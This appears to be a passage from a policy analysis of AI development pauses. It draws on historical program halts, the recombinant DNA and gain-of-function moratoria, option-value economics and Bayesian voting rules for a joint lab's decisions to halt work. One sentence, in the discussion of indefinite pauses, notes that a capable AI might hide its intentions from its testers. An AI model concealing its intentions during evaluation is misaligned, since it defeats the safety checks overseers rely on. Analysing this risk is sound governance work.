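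An owner can reconsider standby every month, though the rule treats it as a single decision. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck model a shipowner whose income depends on changing freight rates. When rates are low, the owner can lay up a ship, paying for basic upkeep, and later reactivate or scrap it. Each switch costs money, so the owner accepts some losses before laying up the ship, then keeps it laid up until rates are well above the level that would cover the running costs of sailing.

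Laying up a ship makes sense in the model only if upkeep is cheap and reactivation costs much less than a new ship. Otherwise the owner should go straight from sailing to scrapping. Standby is also more attractive than the simple rule suggests, because the owner can stop paying for upkeep. Similarly, a developer unsure whether a pause will last three months or three years can keep its team for the first few months, see whether the conditions for restarting look achievable, and then decide whether to keep the team longer.

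### How far the comparison applies to AI

Few of these programs were stopped with the intention of resuming them. Carter meant to end the B-1, the Pentagon meant to end the F-22, and the submarine designers ran short of work because nobody had ordered a new class. Watts Bar 2 comes closest to a planned pause, since TVA stopped work to deal with regulators' concerns and later resumed. A planned pause should be easier to reverse than a cancellation, because people who expect to come back have more reason to label their files and stay in touch with their suppliers.

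The programs that restarted are also a selected group, because somebody judged each one worth the money. The hopeless cases are missing, so average restart costs look lower than they would if someone had tried to restart every halted program. The F-22, for example, will never have an actual restart cost to include in the average. Selection can also make restarts look more expensive, because auditors write long reports about projects that go badly. That is one reason so much information exists about Watts Bar 2 and the Astute.

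Changes to rules and designs make it hard to say what any of the gaps cost. TVA would have faced the post-Fukushima rules even if the reactor had already been running for years, although changing a finished plant might have cost a different amount. New demands caused the trouble with the B-1's electronics and most of the cost of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

Physical suppliers probably matter less to an AI developer than to a fighter program. A factory that made one part for one fighter may close when the orders stop, and it can't be restored from a backup the way training code can. Chipmakers and power companies have other customers, so they would survive one developer's pause, though they might give its place in the queue to someone else. The most fragile supplier may be a small company that writes training tasks or grades answers for one or two developers.

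The F-22's radar and engine went out of production within a few years of the last delivery, and replacing them would have cost far more than refurbishing the tools. AI methods go out of date even faster, so a developer that paused alone for a year could face the cost of a redesign, as the Air Force did, even if it had kept all its files.

The standby rule suggests how large a core team an AI developer might keep. The submarine yards needed 2,500 to 3,000 designers and engineers at the peak of a project, so RAND was recommending that they keep roughly a third. Suppose a developer with 500 frontier researchers keeps 150 of them for a year at $1 million each, or $150 million in total. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $4.8 million a day. If work is certain to resume, the core team has to save about 31 days of wasted cluster time after the restart to cover its cost. If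 there is a 50% chance that work resumes, it has to save about 62 days.

A restarting team could easily waste a month. If a rival is close behind, getting back to work a month sooner may be worth much more than the cluster time. But the calculation assumes that the 150 researchers keep their skills. If they need small experiments to stay in practice, the developer has to add the cost of those experiments to the left side of the rule.

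## Pauses that last longer than planned

Standby costs money every month, so an owner needs to estimate how many months to pay for. The planned length of a pause is a poor guide. In 2012 virologists agreed to a 60-day halt that lasted about a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some related experiments during a review that should have taken 12 months, but the funding stop lasted 38. The laboratories could have resumed much sooner, but they didn't have permission.

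### Why a halt continues by default

A group that is divided, busy or slow tends to continue whatever it is already doing, whether that is working or pausing. Suppose that states with 60 percent of the votes in a joint lab want to resume work. If resuming takes two-thirds of the votes, the halt continues as long as nobody changes their mind. If the halt instead expires after six months unless two-thirds vote to renew it, work restarts on schedule with the same opinions among the members.

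A halt also moves the burden of proof from critics who say the work is dangerous to researchers, who then have to show that it is safe, often without the experiments that could settle the question. Officials have a reason to keep delaying, because they will be blamed if they let work resume and an accident follows, while few people will notice the discoveries lost to another six months of review.

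Vague conditions for ending a pause make it easier to put off deciding whether to resume. A pause that lasts "until we understand the risks" has no obvious end, because there is always more to understand.

A long halt also changes who argues about it. Researchers who wanted to resume take other jobs, so fewer people have a personal interest in restarting, while campaigners who opposed the work from the start have no such reason to leave. In AI, some companies might also come to prefer a halt if it protected their existing models from newer competitors.

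### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

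The letter asked scientists to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. That condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a date to work toward.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that increased with an experiment's risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed special facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Much of the work could go ahead seven months after the letter, although some had to wait for weakened bacteria that nobody had yet developed.

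The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scale into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded and issued them in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976 and describes it as the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States.

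Two weeks after the NIH guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium of its own on the riskier experiments, which Harvard was planning. The council extended it while a board of local residents studied the matter, then allowed the work in February 1977 under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's.

Recombinant DNA research recovered completely after its pause. Scientists used it to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the NIH relaxed its rules several times as experiments continued without apparent harm. It helped that the scientists who called for the pause wanted to do the research themselves, and that they had stopped only a small part of it, so most laboratories had other work. The rules also let safer experiments go first, so evidence about the risks built up while the most dangerous experiments were still on hold.

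### The virus research pauses

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin revealed that they had made forms of a deadly bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Critics feared that the viruses could escape. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues write in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that one purpose was to give governments around the world time to review their policies. Sixty days was far too short for that, and the halt lasted until January 2013, when the researchers ended it only for countries with clear safety rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

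The second halt followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories in 2014. It covered certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. On October 17, NIH announced in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that it would provide no new or continued funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

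The U.S. Government (2014) stated that the pause on funding gain-of-function research would end when it had adopted a policy for funding such studies, following a process "intended to take 12 months". Anyone could tell whether this condition had been met, but the policy had no fixed deadline, and several bodies had to act in turn. The government's biosecurity advisers met to finalize their recommendations on May 24, 2016, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department then had to write its own review procedure. The pause ended on December 19, 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017), 38 months after it began and about 19 months after the advisers had finished.

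*Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 article, had warned of such a delay. It recalled that the same advisers approved an earlier set of recommendations in June 2007, but the government produced no policy until the bird flu experiments forced it to act almost five years later. No experiments were on hold in those years, so the wait did little harm to researchers. An opinion article in Scientific American, critical of the research, complained that discussion of the risks had stalled while the work "steamed ahead". After experiments were paused in 2014, slow policymaking favored the critics instead of the researchers.

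The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21, and 10 of those eventually received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The exemptions limited the damage, but they may also have prolonged the pause by exempting the projects that officials would have found hardest to delay.

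Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reported that Collins thought the other 11 studies were "probably obsolete" and that researchers who wanted to resume them would have to apply again. Federal grants usually last five years or less, so a three-year halt can use up most of a grant's term. KPBS's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reported that Fouchier, whose work had been on hold for years, hoped to resubmit his proposals. Government reviewers approved new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018. The field could therefore resume, but up to half of the halted projects probably never resumed in their original form.

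### Effects on laboratories and careers

The fullest evidence on careers comes from 86 interviews with researchers, officials and others, which the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific conducted for the government's review. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) reports that many researchers had become much less willing to study these viruses at all, even by methods that were still allowed, though others were determined to stay. Several laboratory heads would not put trainees on gain-of-function projects, because another pause could delay the trainees' degrees or first independent jobs. Interviewees expected large laboratories with varied projects to survive a pause, but thought it could ruin a small laboratory with a narrow focus.

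The halt also stopped work it did not officially cover. Several institutions read the government's definition so cautiously that they probably stopped some projects unnecessarily. One biotechnology company even shelved studies that had been exempted because it feared bad publicity.

The manager of one high-security laboratory said that training newcomers had fallen from 70 percent of her time to about 5 percent since 2012. Some of that decline may predate the 2014 pause, so the wider controversy probably contributed. In January 2015, Julie Pfeiffer published an informal poll of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. More than a quarter said they were less likely to work on these viruses in future, 5 percent said they were more likely, and half had not changed their plans. These are opinions and intentions, mostly from people with a stake in the policy, and they don't show how many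 researchers left.

The researchers feared another pause in particular, and one came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. An AI developer whose staff expected repeated pauses might have trouble hiring even while it was allowed to train models.

### Whether an AI pause could become permanent

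In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments might ban it openly, as many have banned human cloning, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. They might also extend a temporary halt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. It then decided to give up nuclear power altogether and closed its last reactors in 2023.

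Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to continue by default if developers have to prove that their systems are safe. Nobody knows how to prove this, because a capable AI might hide its intentions from the people testing it. Some people could also campaign to keep the pause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting jobs. And a longer pause would lead to a bigger jump in AI ability when it ended, so governments might become more afraid to end it.

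*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes two more ways a delay could be repeatedly extended. People may put off a frightening step each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. By the time they are old and would benefit from the medicine that advanced AI might bring, younger people have replaced them and want to wait too.

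Bostrom's simplest timing model can show the harm from such an overrun. It counts only the life expectancy of people alive today, which it assumes is 40 more years without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 years with it. If launching superintelligence now carried a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduced this risk by a fifth each year, the best delay would be about 3.2 years. Waiting longer would make the launch safer still, but about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes each year. After about 7.7 years, people would be no better off than if nobody had waited, so a delay planned for 3.2 years would lose its benefit if it lasted about two and a half times as long. The US virus funding pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. The model leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight would accept a far longer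 delay.

Commercial and military pressure makes a pause more likely to collapse early in most cases, and Barnett and Bostrom both accept much of this argument. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate because any country that becomes one attracts money. AI could offer a country far more, so Barnett doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. Bostrom also thinks that competition would probably prevent endless delay.

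In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, MichaelDickens (2026) argues that the temptation to keep developing AI grows as it becomes more valuable. The same temptation would make a pause harder to maintain, though the argument is about starting one. MichaelDickens also points out that AI might take so many jobs that the public would demand a halt.

The historical cases support the reply better than Barnett's list suggests. Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among the halts that governments later made permanent, but it collapsed in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty. The bans that did become permanent didn't hold back any technology that governments thought they needed to keep up with their rivals. Germany could give up nuclear power without handing a rival a decisive advantage, and cloning people has little military or commercial value.

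A pause is most likely to become permanent if it removes competition. Bostrom considers a front-runner's unilateral pause self-limiting, because it loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if a political movement against AI brought it about. Bostrom worries most about tightly enforced international bans, which leave nowhere for development to continue, and about international bodies with broad discretion over timing. A joint lab whose members had closed their own frontier programs would fit that description well.

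### Ways to end a pause

| Rule for ending | If nobody acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Work resumes | 60-day bird flu halt, 2012 | The danger may remain, or participants may extend the halt anyway |
| Renewal vote | Work resumes | Cambridge city council, 1976 | Staff can't tell how long the halt will last |
| A test to pass | The halt continues | Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | Nobody may know how to design the test |
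| A named body decides | The halt continues | US virus funding pause, 2014 | The body can keep putting off its decision |

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart in 2026, which helps explain why neither of its pauses was prolonged. A joint pause needs a rule that participants trust. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level in AI development, they might suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their largest data centers were idle.

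An expiry date prevents a pause from continuing through neglect, but restarting on schedule could be disastrous if the developer had stopped because of a serious danger that it still hadn't fixed. A joint lab could reduce that risk by matching its precautions to the danger of the work, as Asilomar did. Small training runs and research on existing models would resume automatically on the expiry date. The most dangerous runs would stay on hold until they passed a test. A named body would have to publish its decision to allow or refuse them, with its reasons, by a set date.

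Requiring members to renew a pause frequently makes an accidental extension less likely, but it leaves staff and suppliers unsure every few months whether the pause will end. The virus researchers found it hard to plan a career around that kind of uncertainty. One twelve-month pause that reliably ends on time may drive fewer people away than four consecutive three-month pauses.

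## What restart losses mean for voting rules

The argument from reversibility is that a group should need fewer votes to halt AI development than to release a model, because it can undo a halt. If a long halt leaves losses that nobody can undo, both steps are partly irreversible. The right voting rule then depends on how large each loss is and how likely the danger is.

### The value of waiting

In economics, option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

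Suppose a lab can release a model now or wait three months. Releasing it is worth 50 if the model is safe and −100 if it is harmful. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, so releasing now is worth 20 on average. If the lab will know by then whether the model is safe, it can wait and release the model only if it is safe, which is worth 40 on average. The option value is the difference, 20, so waiting makes sense if the losses from delay are less than 20.

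Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. With E standing for the average over what the lab might learn:

option value = E[best choice after learning] − value of the best choice now

The value of the information a lab gains by waiting is never negative, because the lab can still do what it would have done anyway. It is zero if the lab learns nothing. Bernanke (1980) applied the same reasoning to business in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, arguing that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

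Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. This assumption suits a forest better than an AI program, where researchers learn about dangers partly by building and testing models. If a three-month halt gave the lab only a 10 percent chance of learning the truth, the option value would fall from 20 to 2. A halt that stops safety experiments along with training may therefore have little option value.

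### The value of carrying on

The costs of a precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of money spent on equipment that has only one use.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analyzed a firm that can only start or stop, a simpler case than the laid-up ship. Suppose the firm costs 100 a year to run, 200 to start and 100 to shut down, and the interest rate is 5 percent. An idle firm should start only if its yearly income would be above 110, which covers running costs and interest on the starting cost. An active firm should stop only if its income falls below 95. The true limits are further apart because income is uncertain and may recover after a firm stops or fall after it starts. Between the limits, the firm should keep doing what it is already doing. Dixit found that this range is wide even when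 starting and stopping cost little.

An AI program with large restart losses is in a similar position. The same evidence might justify both continuing a running program and leaving a halted one halted. Restart losses therefore support a higher bar for halting and also for resuming, for which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a supermajority.

The comparison with Dixit's firm has an important limit, because waiting through a bad month costs the firm only a little money, while a lab that keeps training a dangerous model as it waits for better evidence could cause a catastrophe.

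### How likely the danger must be

Let H be the loss from a needless halt, including restart losses, and D the loss from wrongly continuing, beyond what a halt would have cost. Let q be the probability that continuing is harmful. Continuing has an expected loss of qD, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − q)H. The lab should halt when the first is larger, which means when

q > H ÷ (H + D)

If D is 95 and H is 5, the lab should halt when the chance of harm exceeds 5 percent. If staff losses, idle chips and a lost lead raise H to 20, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. A lab that estimates the chance of harm at 10 percent should halt in the first case and continue in the second.

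### How many votes to require

A committee doesn't know the true probability, but its votes contain evidence about it. Suppose n members vote independently and each is right with probability p, whether the work is dangerous or safe. From here on, q is the prior probability of danger, meaning the estimate before anyone votes. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the number of votes to require:

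1. Before the vote, the odds that continuing is harmful are q ÷ (1 − q).
2. A vote to halt is p ÷ (1 − p) times as likely if the work is dangerous as if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds by that ratio. A vote to continue divides them by it.
3. After k votes to halt and n − k to continue, the odds are q ÷ (1 − q) × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(2k − n).
4. The committee should halt if these odds exceed H ÷ D, which is the earlier threshold written as odds.

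Taking logarithms and solving for k gives:

k > n/2 + ln[((1 − q)/q) × (H/D)] ÷ (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general rule, which also covers members with different abilities. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a version that reduces to this formula when all members are equally accurate.

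The table shows how many votes a committee of nine needs to halt, assuming a 20 percent prior probability of danger and a D of 100.

| Loss from a needless halt (H) | Members right 60% of the time | Right 70% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 vote | 3 votes | 4 votes |
| 10 | 4 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
| 50 | 6 votes | 5 votes | 5 votes |

If members are right 70 percent of the time and a needless halt does very little harm, three votes to halt are enough. Even with six members voting to continue, the chance of danger is still almost 2 percent, and at those stakes anything above 1 percent justifies halting.

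At the same accuracy, H has to grow by a factor of about 5.4 to add one vote to the requirement. So although nobody has a precise estimate of restart losses, a governing body needs only a rough one.

If any four members of a nine-member body can halt work, continuing it takes six votes. Forethought would require the same two-thirds share to deploy a model. When H is 50, restart losses remove the asymmetry between halting and continuing, and each needs five votes.

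### Where the formula fails

Members are rarely equally good judges. Under the general rule, someone who is right 90 percent of the time should have about 2.6 times the voting weight of someone who is right 70 percent of the time. The number of votes needed to halt also depends on which mistakes members make, as two cases with H at 10 show. If members notice 90 percent of real dangers but also raise the alarm in half of all safe cases, the committee should require seven votes to halt instead of four. If they recognize 90 percent of safe cases but miss half the dangers, two votes are enough.

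Shared information reduces the number of independent opinions on a committee. If nine members form three groups of three, and the members of each group rely on the same test results, the committee in effect has only three opinions. With H at 50, it should require two groups, or six votes, instead of five. With H at 1, it should halt even if everyone votes to continue, because three opinions aren't enough to rule out the danger. If members discuss everything they know before voting, they may all agree, and then the number of votes required hardly matters.

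Members may also vote strategically. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a careful member should consider the cases where it would. Suppose H is 1 and the committee requires five votes to halt when it should require three. A member who thinks the work is safe can change the result only if four of the other eight have voted to halt. In that case the chance of danger is almost 10 percent, so this member should vote to halt too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone votes to halt whatever the evidence.

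Members who are equally accurate and want the same outcome have no reason to vote against their own judgment if the committee requires the right number of votes. If members differ in accuracy, some may still have a reason to do so. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) found that the best number of votes to require is the same whether or not members vote strategically. But this result can fail when members are more confident in some judgments than in others and choose how sure they must be before voting to halt.

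All of this assumes that members share the same goals, but states in a joint lab may not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in rules that states could change by vote. It warns that a controlling group could write rules to slow down a chip or model used mainly by one country, so major states would want the power to block changes. They might want the same power over halts, since a state that contributes few staff or chips loses little when work stops.

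### Requiring more votes for longer halts

A needless halt does more harm the longer it lasts, so longer halts should usually require more votes. In the next table, each day of delay causes a loss of 0.05 when D is 100, and restart losses begin after the first week. These amounts are invented. The committee is the same as before, with members who are right 70 percent of the time.

| Length of halt | H from delay alone | Votes needed | H with restart losses | Votes needed |
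|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 week | 0.35 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4.5 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 year | 18 | 5 | 75 | 6 |

Small minorities could order short halts under this schedule, while a year-long halt would need the votes of two-thirds of the members. Letting each of the nine founding members of Forethought's joint lab use the kill switches alone would make sense for stopping work for a day, but not for a month.

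Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for emergency halts also become stricter with time. The first justification is due within about an hour, and the board becomes involved several hours later. Someone could sabotage the project by halting a run, but Hastings-Woodhouse expects the need for senior approval to limit the damage. Letting staff only request a halt would be safer, though a review might take too long if the danger were immediate.

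If two members can stop work for a week and there is no limit on repeat halts, a minority could keep work stopped all year. A charter could limit minorities to a fixed number of halt days per year, and require new evidence or more votes for a second halt over the same concern.

After the September 11 attacks, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper schedule for emergency powers. A simple majority of Congress could approve them for a couple of months, but successive renewals would need 60, 70 and 80 percent. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a critical reply, objected to letting ordinary constitutional law openly give way in an emergency. Ackerman's schedule makes sense when the main fear is that a government will hold on to its powers. For AI, an 80 percent threshold among nine members means eight votes. With a 20 percent prior probability of danger, the formula requires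 that many only if a needless halt is more than 17 times as bad as wrongly continuing.

The number of votes required to extend a halt also should not keep rising forever. A vote to extend can affect only future losses, and in the restarted weapons programs that RAND studied, most of the loss came in the first year or two. Once a team has scattered, another year mainly adds delay, so the committee in the table should need five votes rather than six. New evidence matters too, because months of reassuring tests should lower everyone's estimate of the danger.

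A governing body can also require more votes for a broader halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. People could keep using current AI and training small models, which would preserve some income and practice. But the agreement would also restrict research into AI algorithms, so many researchers would lose their usual work. A joint lab could let a minority of voters stop its largest training runs but require a majority to stop research.

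Some short halts need no vote when they begin. Forethought's one-month US pause would start when AI crossed capability thresholds that governments had defined beforehand.

### Making standby a condition

A charter could also require funding for standby before a long halt takes effect. Suppose that paying a core team and keeping the chips cuts the loss from a needless three-month halt from 12 to 6, including the cost of standby. The committee should then need four votes instead of five. The lower threshold would give members who want a halt a reason to support standby, and the funding would reassure members who fear the lab might never recover.

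Opponents could block a halt by refusing to pay for standby, so members should set the money aside when they found the lab, before anyone proposes a halt. If the fund runs out, the charter could require more votes to extend the halt, instead of letting work restart automatically.

The charter could waive the condition for staff when the chance of resuming is too low to justify paying them.

### Whether restart losses are large enough to matter

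People who fear a catastrophe can reasonably answer that restart losses are tiny by comparison. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is a little less than a year of world output. A needless year-long halt costs $200 billion in delay alone, or $1 trillion with generous restart losses. The same committee should require these numbers of votes:

| Prior probability of catastrophe | Needless halt costs $200 billion | Needless halt costs $1 trillion |
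|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 |

Restart losses add one vote to the requirement in every row, while moving from the top row to the bottom adds three, so members who disagree about the right threshold probably disagree mostly about the danger. But for someone who puts the danger at 0.1 percent, restart losses raise the requirement from a simple majority to two-thirds, which could easily decide a vote.

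A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost far more than $100 trillion, and a higher figure would reduce the number of votes needed to halt. But a halt can make a catastrophe more likely if a less careful rival takes the lead. In RogerDearnaley's example, AI was 20 percentage points less likely to go well if someone other than the cautious company built it. If a needless halt has a 5 percent chance of handing the race to such a rival, it adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $1 trillion if a catastrophe costs $100 trillion. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is $10 trillion, and with a 1 percent prior probability of danger the committee should require six votes.

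This is the best reason to set a high bar for a long unilateral pause. It is much weaker for a joint pause that participants can verify. Losing money and staff is rarely enough to justify requiring more than a simple majority unless the danger is very unlikely.

### Exaggerated restart losses

Members who don't want to halt have a reason to exaggerate restart losses. They also control much of the evidence, because only the developer knows how good its records are or which employees have offers from rivals. Advocates of new nuclear warheads used the loss of Fogbank in a similar way.

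The formula offers some protection against exaggeration, because someone would have to overstate H more than fivefold to be sure of adding a vote. Members who weigh the losses privately when they vote are less protected. Suppose a member thinks the chance of danger is 10 percent and D is 100. If H is 10, the threshold is about 9 percent, so the member should vote to halt. If the developer persuades the member that H is 20, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, so the member should vote to continue.

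A joint lab could therefore use an independent estimate of restart losses to set the number of votes required in advance, and ask members to vote only on whether the work is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes that one team estimate risks and others decide what to do about them. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a project's incentives will favor people who make less cautious safety assessments. A team that estimates restart losses would need protection from the same pressure.

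A developer could increase its real restart losses by keeping poor records and signing contracts without pause clauses, then cite those losses as a reason not to halt. To discourage this, the estimate of restart losses could exclude those that reasonable preparation would have prevented. The developer would still suffer the excluded losses, so it should also inspect its preparations before a dispute begins.

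Supporters of a halt have the opposite temptation. Some might call a halt easily reversible to win votes while hoping that it becomes permanent.

A vote on standby funding would help reveal these motives. A member who sincerely fears restart losses should want to fund standby, and so should one who sincerely wants a temporary halt. Opposition would therefore be a warning sign, though some members might think standby too expensive or be unable to afford their share.
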